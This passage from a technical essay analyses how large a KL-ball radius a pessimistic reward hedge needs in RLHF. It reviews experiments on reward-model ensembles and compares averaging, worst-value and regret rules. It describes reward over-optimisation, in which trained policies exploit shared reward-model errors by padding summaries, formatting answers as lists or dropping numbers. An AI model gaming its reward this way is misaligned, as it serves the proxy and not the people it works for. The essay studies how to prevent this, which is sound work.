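| 100 | 2.51$s$ | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24$s$ | 5.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
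| 60,000 | 4.27$s$ | 9.1 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

The required radius is smaller if the responses differ in quality, because a high score is then partly a sign of a good response. If quality varies as much as the error does, the radius needed for a thousand candidates falls by half, to 2.6 nats. The required radius would be zero if $P$ were exactly the correct posterior, because that posterior avoids the selection error by itself. The radius has to make up for the difference between that posterior and the $P$ we have.

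Making the radius large enough to cover the inflation doesn't change which of these candidates wins, because the hedge subtracts the same amount from each. It matters when the winner is compared with an answer whose reward is better known, such as one from the reference policy. The guarantee for pessimistic policies also depends on the radius covering the inflation.

A small ensemble can't provide a penalty this large. With ten reward models, the largest possible penalty is the gap between their mean and minimum scores, which averages 1.54 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. By the same table, that is enough for choosing among about ten candidates. Choosing among a thousand would take roughly a thousand reward models, if the ensemble's spread equals the error in its mean. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) reports this ceiling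 in an inventory problem, where one of the KL methods gave overlapping results at radii of 5 and 10 because it used a finite number of scenarios.

All of this treats each response separately. With a single adversary for the whole policy, the requirement is much larger. Suppose the policy picks the best of $n$ responses on each of $N$ prompts, with independent errors throughout. The errors that $P$ anticipates average out across prompts, so the standard deviation of the policy's mean reward is only $s/\sqrt{N}$. The inflation doesn't average out, because selection favours positive errors on every prompt. A single adversary therefore needs

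$$C = N\log n$$

which for 100 prompts and a thousand candidates each is about 690 nats. Put differently, selection has chosen among $n^N$ possible policies.

Errors in real reward models are far from independent, which limits how large the radius must be. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features with a well-calibrated normal distribution over the weights, a radius a little over $d/2$ covers every policy at once, however extensive the search, as shown in the section on reward errors. With 4,096 features, this upper limit is about 2,100 nats for 95 per cent confidence, so it is of little use unless the number of features is small.

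### The same square root from the policy's side

Reinforcement learning has no fixed number of candidates, but the previous section's lower bound on the true reward gives a similar result in terms of how far the policy has moved. Let $e(y)$ be the amount by which the learned reward overrates response $y$. Rearranged, with $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, it is known as the Donsker-Varadhan bound:

$$E_{\pi}[e] \ \le\ \frac{1}{\lambda}\left\{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log E_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{\lambda e}\right]\right\}$$

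Suppose the errors average zero under the reference policy and are *sub-Gaussian* with scale $s$, meaning that the last logarithm is at most $\lambda^2s^2/2$, its value for a normal distribution. Choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

$$E_{\pi}[e] \ \le\ s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

For best-of-1,000 sampling, the KL is 5.9 nats and the bound is $3.44s$, compared with an actual inflation of $3.24s$. The inequality applies to any policy, however it was trained.

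Wang and colleagues use the same formula for the absolute size of the error. They point out that it still contains an unknown term, the average of the exponential under the reference policy, which they treat as a constant because the reference policy doesn't change. The remaining part, the policy's KL, can be observed.

The bound has the same form as the hedge's deduction of $s\sqrt{2C}$, which suggests that the radius should be at least as large as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. This is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, because $s$ measures a different kind of variation in each formula. In the hedge's deduction, the policy is fixed and $s$ measures how much its reward varies *across reward models*. In the Donsker-Varadhan bound, there is one learned reward with one set of errors, and $s$ measures how much those errors vary *across responses* from the reference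 policy.

The two values of $s$ can differ greatly. An error that all the reward models share creates no spread across models but may vary a great deal across responses. Adding a different constant to each model's scores creates spread across models but no variation across responses. The two values are equal in the simple case above, where errors are independent across responses and the ensemble's spread has the right size.

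The radius must be larger still if the reward models in the ensemble disagree too little. If they disagree only a third as much as they should, a policy at 5.9 nats would need a radius nine times as large, or 53 nats.

### Why a fixed radius is outgrown

Under this rule, a radius of 2 nats is large enough until the policy's KL divergence reaches 2 nats. After that, the learned reward can exceed the true reward by more than the hedge subtracts. Best-of-60,000 sampling exceeds 2 nats by a wide margin, and reinforcement learning usually goes further.

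Starting with a larger radius makes the hedge too conservative early in training. With $C = 10$, the hedge subtracts $4.5s$ from a response's reward throughout training. When the policy has moved only 0.1 nats, the inflation is at most $0.45s$, so the hedge is ten times as large as it needs to be and may reject genuine improvements.

Measuring rewards relative to the reference policy softens this. The improvement of a policy that has barely moved has almost no spread, so the deduction starts near zero and grows during training. But a fixed radius still subtracts a fixed number of standard deviations, and selection raises the number required. A run that scores 512 responses per step produces 512 scores in its first step and 512,000 over 1,000 steps, so the natural logarithm of the total rises from 6.2 to 13.1.

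The radius should therefore depend on how much optimisation has taken place. Wang and colleagues use a different kind of set, but their budget likewise grows with the policy's KL. In a KL ball, setting $C$ equal to the policy's KL turns the deduction into $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. This is a policy penalty whose strength depends on how much the reward models disagree, so it barely penalises responses on which they agree, even when they share the same error.

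### Tuning the radius against a better evaluator

Recent work has not produced a formula that avoids these problems. Papamichalis and colleagues, who use Watson and Holmes's ball for network models, study how the worst case grows with the radius but mostly take the radius as given. Wang and colleagues set their starting budget with a pilot run. Chen and colleagues state that no one can tell from training data alone how contaminated future data will be, so they choose the size of their set by validation.

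The radius for a reward model can be validated by training policies at several radii and asking a better evaluator, such as careful human judges, which policy is best. This measures the quality of the answers directly, so it accounts for misspecification, selection and a badly calibrated spread, all of which affect that quality.

One objection is that anyone with a better evaluator should train on it directly. I think this objection is decisive if the evaluator is practical to query throughout training, as a larger reward model might be. The larger model should then be the learned reward, or at least part of $P$, and the team would still have to choose a radius for that model.

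The objection is weaker if each judgement is expensive, because choosing a radius takes far fewer judgements than training a reward model. Comparing ten radii with 400 judgements each takes 4,000 judgements and measures each policy's win rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Gao and colleagues labelled 100,000 pairs to train their reward models.

Tuning the radius also optimises only weakly against the evaluator. By the calculation for best-of-$n$, picking the best of ten equally good policies overstates the chosen policy's win rate by about $1.54 \times 2.5 \approx 4$ points on average. Training directly on the same judges would search over every response the policy could give, with far more room to exploit the judges' mistakes, so an evaluator can be good enough to choose a radius and still be unsafe as a training target.

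The team could instead use the judgements to decide when to stop training, tune the policy KL penalty, or retrain the reward models with answers from the current policy. Retraining gives the reward models data on the specific answers they overrate, whereas a radius only lowers the reward estimate in proportion to the models' existing disagreement. A tuned radius has to work better than these alternatives with the same number of judgements, not just better than no hedge.

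The result also depends on the evaluator being more accurate where the reward models err. If the judges overrate padded answers as much as the reward models do, the validation will favour a small radius and the padding will remain. A radius tuned for one run may also not suit a longer run, more candidates or a retrained ensemble. Tuning the rate at which $C$ grows with the policy's KL would probably transfer better than tuning $C$ itself.

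Chen and colleagues' experiment on Californian house prices suggests a way to tune the radius without a better evaluator. They fitted their models in the east of the state and tested them in the west. They chose the settings by cross-validation over geographical blocks within the east, so that each validation block lay some distance from the fitting data. Their method, which uses a contamination set rather than a KL ball, had a mean absolute error 13 per cent lower than the best alternative, a Wasserstein method.

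A team could do something similar with existing comparisons by fitting the reward models to short answers and choosing the radius that works best on long ones, or by fitting them to answers from an early policy and choosing the radius that works best on answers from a later one. Annotators have already labelled these comparisons, so the test requires only computing time. This radius allows for a shift about as large as the one between the two sets of answers, but training may well produce a larger shift.

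## What happened when pessimistic rewards were tried?

The main experiments with pessimistic rewards, from 2023 to 2026, tested methods related to the worst-case rule. None of them put a KL ball of stated radius around a distribution over reward models, so the evidence about the rule itself is indirect. For several of the methods, though, one can work out roughly which ball they correspond to.

### How close the experiments come to a KL ball

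Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, mostly used ensembles of five reward models. As shown earlier, averaging five scores corresponds to a radius of zero, and taking the lowest corresponds to any radius of at least 1.61 nats. Both teams also tried rules between these extremes. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted one standard deviation from the mean, which matches a radius of half a nat when scores are normally distributed. Coste and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the variance, which approximates a fixed penalty per nat of divergence. All these rules apply the worst case to each response separately.

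Zhang and colleagues came closest to using a real radius. They used a single adversary for the whole policy and treated the size of their ellipsoid of last-layer weights as a setting to tune, trying squared sizes of 1, 5, 10 and 15. By the conversion given earlier, which is not theirs, these are KL balls of 0.5, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 nats.

The method of Xu and colleagues is closer to the multiplier form. Their adversary changes the reward model itself, and pays $\beta$ for each nat by which the changed model fits the human comparisons worse. Suppose the candidate reward models form a finite list with equal prior probabilities, and let $\mathcal{L}(r)$ be candidate $r$'s total log-loss on the comparisons. The posterior $P(r)$ is then proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(r)}$, and moving all the weight onto one candidate takes a divergence of

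$$\log\frac{1}{P(r)} = \mathcal{L}(r) + \text{constant}$$

So penalising the loss is the same as penalising the divergence, except that this adversary must choose a single reward model instead of a mixture.

Two other experiments used methods less similar to a worst-case expectation over a Kullback-Leibler ball. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, combined one reward score with the lowest of five. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalised unfamiliar responses without using a distribution over reward models.

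A pessimistic method can beat ordinary training for reasons other than pessimism. Averaging several reward models removes some of their errors, and keeping the policy near the reference policy also reduces over-optimisation. The experiments differ a good deal in how well they separate these effects from the effect of pessimism.

### The first ensembles

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward method of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Their proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The reward models in each ensemble shared a pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They ran each experiment twice, once with clean labels and once with a random quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators.

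In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and about 75 per cent when they were noisy. With clean labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards avoided over-optimisation as well as the pessimistic rules did. With noisy labels, averaging led to over-optimisation, while taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. This is reasonable evidence that pessimism has some benefit over averaging when reward models are small and labels are poor.

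Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a policy KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially. With noisy labels, the averaged ensemble did best with a coefficient of 0.1 and the pessimistic rules with 0.01. Pessimism therefore seems to have reduced the policy KL penalty needed without removing the need for one.

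The team also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance among the models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20 per cent under a variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved towards responses on which the models disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this.

Random label flips are an easy test for an ensemble because they contain no consistent error for all the models to learn. If annotators regularly mistook length for quality, the models could all learn that mistake.

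### Where the ensemble's gains came from

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences to study what makes the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

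The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57 per cent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40 per cent if they did not. Reinforcement learning then made them disagree more.

The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

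| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, average | Pretraining ensemble, average | Pretraining ensemble, average minus one standard deviation | Pretraining ensemble, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |

At the largest size, averaging models with shared pretraining gained 2 points, and varying the pretraining gained another 2.7. Taking the minimum instead of the average then lost 1.7. Pessimism helped only the smallest models, by a point or less. On a dialogue task, a single model won 77.9 per cent of the time. The 3-billion-parameter ensemble with varied pretraining won 81.6 per cent with the average and 79.7 per cent with the average minus a standard deviation.

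Results were mixed under reinforcement learning, which optimises the reward harder. With the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty tried, subtracting a standard deviation helped fine-tuning ensembles but hurt pretraining ensembles on both tasks. In dialogue, doubling the KL penalty for a single small reward model raised the evaluator's reward from −0.35 to 1.03, nearly as much as replacing that model with an averaged pretraining ensemble, which raised it to 1.22.

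These results appear to contradict those of Coste and colleagues, but the conditions were different. Choosing among 12,500 responses amounts to 8.4 nats of optimisation, compared with 3.2 for 64, and the radius needed to offset selection grows with the number of candidates. Most of Coste and colleagues' reward models were also much smaller. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests that the minimum can also do worse than the average because it discards every score but the lowest, which is wasteful when the ensemble is small or its members are strongly correlated.

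### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for faults that ensembles had failed to prevent, and found five. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the human comparisons to roughly 50 per cent. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. (A short summary with no numbers contains little that could be false.)

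This real system failed in the same way as the earlier length example. Its reward models had learned slight but genuine tendencies, such as a preference for somewhat longer summaries, and all of them extended these tendencies far beyond the data. The plots show an averaged ensemble, but taking the minimum could hardly have done much better, because every member scored the changes as improvements.

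The evaluator may have shared some of these errors, since it was trained on the same preferences. A second evaluator, a PaLM-2 model not trained on those preferences, detected more over-optimisation. Every ensemble still beat a single reward model under this second evaluator, so the benefit of averaging doesn't depend on the first.

### Cheaper substitutes for the ensemble

Later work has largely replaced these early designs, mainly to save memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward models with a single model that had three scoring heads. The two performed about equally well when scored by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, and the three-headed model needed one pass through the training data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other successors, including ensembles of low-rank adapters, averages of the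 reward models' parameters, and mixtures of experts, in which each prompt activates only part of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty either with an ensemble or by prompting a language model.

Averaging the parameters produces a single reward model, which leaves no disagreement for an adversary to use. Parameter averaging became a serious alternative, which is consistent with the finding that most of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging. Shared heads and adapters keep some disagreement, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that common pretraining like theirs limits diversity.

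### Pessimism or just a weaker signal?

Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is small by the standards of 2026, against a reward model with five heads. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies a nominal score $\hat r$, and training uses

$$\lambda\,\hat r + (1-\lambda)\min_i r_i$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary training. After 800 steps, average accuracy on a set of benchmarks was 2.42 per cent higher with $\lambda = 0.4$ than with ordinary training, and 2.03 per cent higher with $\lambda = 0.6$. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99 and 1.40 per cent respectively.

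The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning, not the helpfulness that the reward model is supposed to score. A gain could therefore mean only that training did less damage to what the model already knew. One of the team's experiments supports this reading. They replaced the rewards with random numbers and trained for 200 steps. Performance fell most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of five random rewards, and least when every reward was zero. The team attributes this to the minimum narrowing the range of rewards, which brings training closer to the harmless case of a constant reward.

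Some of the gain from taking the minimum probably did come from pessimism, and not just from the narrower spread of scores. If five scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, their minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67, so a policy trained on it with the same policy KL penalty tends to stay closer to the reference policy. The average of the five has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so if the narrower spread explained the whole gain, averaging should be even safer. In the team's real training runs, averaging did worse than the minimum and tended to reduce performance late in training.

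### One adversary for the whole policy

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, AdvPO, on 7-billion-parameter models with real preference data. To compare two policies, they had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the ties and the cases where its two verdicts disagreed. AdvPO also subtracts the scores of reference answers, as described earlier. The table shows wins minus losses in percentage points.

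| Comparison | Dialogue (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs ordinary training | 6.5 | 20 |
| AdvPO vs ordinary training | 11 | 57 |
| AdvPO vs ordinary training with reference answers | 10.5 | 16 |
| AdvPO vs AdvPO without reference answers | 6 | 57 |
| AdvPO vs penalty on each response | 11.5 | 37 |

Most of the 57-point margin on summaries disappears when ordinary training also gets reference answers. This is surprising, because in ordinary training the reference answer's score is a constant for each prompt and doesn't affect which policy is best. The reference answers may have helped by making training less noisy. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full method by as much as ordinary training did, so on this task the adversary alone probably achieved little.

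The third row is the best measure of the effect of pessimism itself. By my calculation, the 95 per cent interval for the 16-point margin runs from about −3 to 35, and the one for dialogue from about 0 to 21. Pessimism probably helped, but the samples are too small to say by how much. In the last row, a single adversary did better than separate ones, but the method with separate adversaries had no reference answers, which may explain the difference.

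The team also chose final checkpoints differently for the two methods. They took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward for ordinary training, but looked for high reward without steadily rising uncertainty for AdvPO. The validation reward probably came from the learned reward model. If so, choosing the highest reward tends to select an over-optimised checkpoint, and some of AdvPO's advantage may come from early stopping.

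In a separate test with a gold reward model and no policy KL penalty, AdvPO prevented the decline that occurred under ordinary training. Its policy also stayed close to the reference policy. The adversary thus acted as a KL penalty would, though it may have blocked changes more selectively.

The results of Xu and colleagues are harder to explain in this way because their method uses one reward model, so there is nothing to average. The adversary first lowers that model's scores for the summaries that best-of-$n$ sampling picks, and Xu and colleagues then train a policy with no KL penalty.

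On the Reddit summaries, best-of-$n$ sampling with the adjusted reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.0 per cent with the original model. Reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward performed about as well as direct preference optimisation and its robust variants, or better. It clearly outperformed them on film reviews, where the true reward is available.

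The policy trained on summaries had a high KL divergence from the reference policy, so staying close to the reference does not explain its good results. This is the strongest evidence in the group that pessimism about the reward can work by itself. The adversary can also penalise outputs in ways that no member of a fixed ensemble would, provided that it still fits the comparisons. But the summaries lost to human-written ones more often than they won, and the tasks were narrow.

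### A penalty that works better without the reward

Yu and colleagues tried pessimism in best-of-$n$ sampling on problems with checkable answers. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so the evaluation didn't depend on another reward model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 responses to each problem.

A small network measures how unfamiliar a response is. It was trained to predict the reward model's internal features on the Llama model's typical responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It predicts well on similar responses and badly on unusual ones, so its squared error can serve as the penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each is chosen from 512 responses.

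| Test | Learned reward alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the learned reward alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent on GSM8K and 17.3 per cent on BigBench-Hard, then fell as the number of responses increased. The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward was almost as good as using the penalty on GSM8K, and better on the other two tests.

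Most of the gain therefore came from staying near typical responses. On the harder tests, this reward model did more harm than good at 512 responses, and ignoring it completely would have been the best hedge. The method may also work better on maths than on tasks such as essay writing, because the most typical answer to a maths problem is often the correct one.

The penalty depends on how the network measures unfamiliarity. With features from a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 responses never rose above 74.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for the reward model's features at the same weight. A useful hedge seems to require information about which unusual features affect the score, and a distribution over last-layer weights also contains that information.

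Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear case, that the advantage over ordinary best-of-$n$ grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, the same rate at which selection inflates normally distributed errors.

### KL balls around the preference data

Another group of methods uses the same mathematics but puts the ball around the training data. In 2025, researchers introduced robust versions of direct preference optimisation with KL or Wasserstein balls. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) describes this work and extends it to online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses.

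Here $P$ is the distribution of training examples, each of which might be a prompt, two responses and a label. The adversary gives more weight to the examples that the policy fits worst, and training minimises the resulting loss. This protects against a change in users or in what they ask for. Suppose 10 per cent of the training prompts are about law, but 30 per cent of the prompts in actual use will be. The ball covers this change if its radius is at least

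$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

The same approach can cover a change in the mix of preferences, for example if most annotators liked brief answers but most users want detail.

Over-optimisation is a different problem from distribution shift, because the policy causes it by moving to responses that the training comparisons don't contain. If no training response is longer than 500 words, reweighting the examples can't add a longer one. Sahu and Wells blur this distinction by using "overoptimization" as another name for distribution shift.

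A ball around the data can also make label noise worse. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong at random and the model correctly predicts that annotators will choose the better response 75 per cent of the time. Wrong labels have a higher loss, so the adversary gives them more weight. Within a radius of 0.14 nats, it can raise their share to one half. The safest prediction is then that the two responses are equally good, which discards what the comparisons had shown. The policy becomes more cautious, but only because smaller reward differences move it less far from the reference policy.

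The online version comes closer to the problem of over-optimisation. At each step, it samples two responses from the current policy and adjusts their probabilities to match the difference in their rewards, so the data include new kinds of response as the policy produces them. Sahu and Wells tested it with KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein balls on three tasks, including one that combines several rewards and one on the helpfulness and harmlessness of a chatbot. It outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods on mixtures of preferences that were absent from training. But the scores still come from a fixed reward function. If that function overrates long answers, the adversary can change how much each pair of responses counts, but it has no second reward model to correct the scores.

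## Is the worst value the right thing to guard against?

In the worked example, response A gets 1 from all ten reward models, while B gets 2 from eight and −1 from two. The worst-value rule soon selects A as the ball grows. But if the eight models are right, always giving A scores one point less per answer than always giving B, and the worst-value rule does not account for this loss. The loss is the policy's *regret*, which is how much less it scores than the best policy under the same reward. A third rule minimises the worst regret.

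Some critics of the worst-value rule think a well-built average over reward models is already as cautious as anyone can justify. Others would keep the adversary but have it maximise the policy's regret instead of minimising its value.

### The case for the average

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that some apparent cases of Goodhart's law are optimal behaviour. He thinks we fear them because we know we have left key information about the reward out of the calculation. The remedy would then be to include that information, and taking a minimum is a poor way to do so because it discards known trade-offs.

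Suppose that exactly one of a thousand conditions is essential, so all value is lost if it fails, but nobody knows which. Each candidate reward function treats a different condition as the essential one. If one condition fails, the average across the candidates falls by 0.1 per cent, but the minimum falls to zero. Anyone who maximises the minimum will therefore give up almost anything to keep all thousand. If one condition has already failed, the minimum is zero however well everything else is going, so sacrificing nearly all the remaining value for a tiny chance of restoring that condition counts as an improvement.

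Averaging over the candidates can also give a cautious objective, provided that they include steep penalties. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that some quantity is disastrous and lowers the reward by $e^x$ at level $x$. The average subtracts $0.01e^x$ for this, while the minimum subtracts $e^x$. The average's penalty is the same curve shifted to the right by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 units, so even a hundredfold error in the weight only moves the point at which the penalty becomes serious.

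More generally, any reason to prefer a minimum to an average is itself information. If averaging causes a problem, one can estimate how bad it is and how much would be worth giving up to avoid it, then build the answer into the candidates or their weights. This argument is not a proof, and it depends on modelling the right variables in the right way. Omitting a variable can still be ruinous, and so can treating an essential variable as merely valuable.

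### What an average can sacrifice

In his reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski questions whether averaging reward functions makes them safe to maximise. A weighted average of roughly right functions is itself only roughly right, so if maximising such functions is dangerous, maximising the average may be too. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but it is unclear why it would withstand unlimited optimisation.

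A candidate's weight determines how much the others must gain to offset a loss in it, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the outcome. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward has a weight of 20 per cent. Maximising the average will take the true reward from 1 to 0 whenever this raises the others by more than 0.25 on average. Only a weight above one half rules this out, because the others can't gain more than 1. Demski expects hard optimisation to find such trade-offs. The candidates give similar scores to familiar plans, since they all fit the same feedback, but there are many more unfamiliar plans, and some of these will score extremely high on most candidates and terribly on the rest.

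In the comments, Armstrong answered that the threshold of one half assumes a true reward that is roughly linear in resources. If the true reward falls steeply when something important disappears, a small weight is enough to protect it. For example, a weight of 1 per cent would be enough if the possible loss were 100 instead of 1.

Demski also worries about calibration. Suppose options with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower those estimates. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this correction unless one of the candidates is true, and no method can become calibrated on extreme values it has rarely encountered. Asking the overseer more questions would help, but Demski points out that further questions eventually stop being worthwhile, and optimisation then acts on whatever candidates remain. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*,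 also sees harmful proxies as a problem for applying decision theory.

Armstrong agrees with Demski that the candidates have to include the true reward function. He hopes to ensure this by defining people's values as the result of an explicit procedure, so that a large enough set contains that result by construction. Demski suspects that people don't have an exact reward function, and would prefer guarantees that don't require one.

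### Where the KL ball falls between them

The KL ball makes the same assumption about the candidates as the average does, but a weaker one about their weights. In the example with a thousand conditions, a radius of 0.1 nats lets the adversary raise one candidate's weight from 0.1 per cent to about 3.7 per cent. The hedge would then give up as much as 3.7 per cent of the value to keep a condition from failing, while the average would give up 0.1 per cent and the minimum would give up all of it. The hedge becomes the same as the minimum only when the radius reaches 6.9 nats. The objection about lost trade-offs is therefore decisive against very large radii but fairly weak against small ones.

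The ball also helps with Demski's bargains, as long as a decent compromise exists. Suppose some policy scores at least 0.5 under every candidate. The hedge then rejects any policy that gives the true reward zero, once the adversary can raise that reward's weight $w$ above one half. This takes a radius just over

$$-\tfrac12\ln\big(4w(1-w)\big)$$

which is 0.22 nats for a starting weight of 20 per cent and 1.6 nats for 1 per cent. Without a compromise there is no such guarantee, because the adversary can just as easily shift weight *away* from the true reward when it judges a policy that serves only that reward.

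The comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* mention another option: raise each candidate reward to the power of its weight, then multiply the results. The product is zero if any candidate with a positive weight gives zero, so there is never a benefit to driving one of them to zero to raise the others. Unlike the ball, this method has no radius to choose, but its results depend heavily on where each reward's zero is set.

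Armstrong's claim that a better mixture could always do as well is true of the ball, because the minimax theorem mentioned earlier guarantees that such a mixture exists. But nobody could write that mixture down in advance, and the adversary is a way of finding it. If the true reward has no weight in the original mixture and no other candidate penalises what it would penalise, the mixture the adversary finds will be no safer than the original.

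### Judging policies by their differences

Watson and Holmes briefly consider a different target for the adversary. They define a pairwise loss, $L_a(\theta) - L_{a'}(\theta)$, as the regret of having chosen action $a$ instead of $a'$, and find its worst expected value over the same KL ball. The derivation doesn't change, and the least favourable distribution is again a tilted one:

$$Q \propto P\,e^{\lambda\left(L_a - L_{a'}\right)}$$

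This leads to a local version of admissibility, a classical test for discarding bad options. An action is locally inadmissible at radius $C$ if no distribution in the ball makes it the best choice. Worst-case values computed separately for each action can't reveal this, because each comes from a different distribution. Suppose policy $\pi$ earns 0.2 more than $\pi'$ under every reward model, and each policy's reward has a standard deviation of 1. At half a nat, each policy's expected reward spans a range two points wide, and the two ranges overlap almost completely even though $\pi'$ is never the better policy.

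The natural rival for a trained policy is the reference policy. If the two rewards are jointly normal under $P$, with standard deviations $s$ and $s_0$ and correlation $\rho$, the worst-case improvement is

$$(\mu - \mu_0) - \sqrt{2C}\,\sqrt{s^2 + s_0^2 - 2\rho s s_0}$$

Any uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels, including the arbitrary constants in reward models' scores, so the hedge penalises only the spread of the difference. Suppose one trained policy mostly tidies up the reference policy's answers and another gives quite different ones. Both have an average improvement of 0.5, and all three policies have a standard deviation of 1. The two trained policies then have the same worst value. But if the first has a correlation of 0.9 with the reference policy and the second has none, their worst-case improvements at half a nat are 0.05 and −0.91 respectively.

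A policy with a positive worst-case improvement beats the reference policy under every distribution in the ball, which is a demanding test. Staying with the reference policy always scores exactly zero, even when it forgoes a large gain that all but a few reward models expect. Full regret does charge for that, because it compares the policy with the best alternative under each distribution:

$$\max_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le C}\ \Big\{\max_{\beta} E_Q[J(\beta)] - E_Q[J(\pi)]\Big\}$$

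where $\beta$ ranges over all policies. For responses A and B, a radius of 0.1 nats lets the combined weight of the two dissenting models range from 4.6 to 39.5 per cent. The worst regret is 0.19 for always giving B and 0.86 for always giving A. The best mixture gives B 82 per cent of the time, whereas the worst-value rule never gives it at this radius.

Under the regret rule, the policy still chooses B a third of the time, even when the adversary can put all its weight on any model. If the dissenters are right, its average reward is 0.33, compared with 1 for always choosing A. If they are wrong, its average reward is 1.33.

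A drawback of the regret rule is that uncertainty about a response can count in the response's favour. Suppose a safe response is known to be worth 0, and another has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The average and worst-value rules would never give the second response. With a KL radius of half a nat, the regret rule gives it a quarter of the time, because it might be worth as much as 0.5. This seems risky if training tends to find responses that reward models wrongly overrate.

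### A regret rule for language models

Minimising the worst regret is usually much harder computationally than maximising the worst value, but Wang and colleagues found a case where it is easy. They start from a single learned reward and use a Wasserstein set, so the adversary can introduce new reward functions. For each prompt, it can change the rewards $r_i$ of the possible responses by at most $\delta$ in total.

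The adversary's best move is to spend the whole budget raising one response. This raises the best available reward by $\delta$ but the policy's own average by only $\delta\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the policy gives that response. The worst regret is therefore

$$\delta + \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i$$

and the adversary picks a response with a high score that the policy seldom gives. To limit the damage, the policy has to give some probability to the strongest competitors of its favourite. The exact solution resembles pouring water to a common level. There is a threshold $t$, and every response except the top one gets a probability of $(r_i - t)/\delta$ if its score is above $t$ and zero otherwise. The top response gets the rest. As $\delta$ grows, the threshold falls and more responses come into use.

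The worst-value rule with the same set behaves differently because its adversary lowers the reward of the most probable response. The penalty is therefore $\delta$ times that response's probability, whatever its score. This table gives the probabilities, in per cent, for three responses with learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.

| Budget $\delta$ | Smallest worst regret | Highest worst value |
|---|---|---|
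| 0.1 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 70, 30, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| 1 | 60, 40, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| 3 | 47, 40, 13 | 33, 33, 33 |

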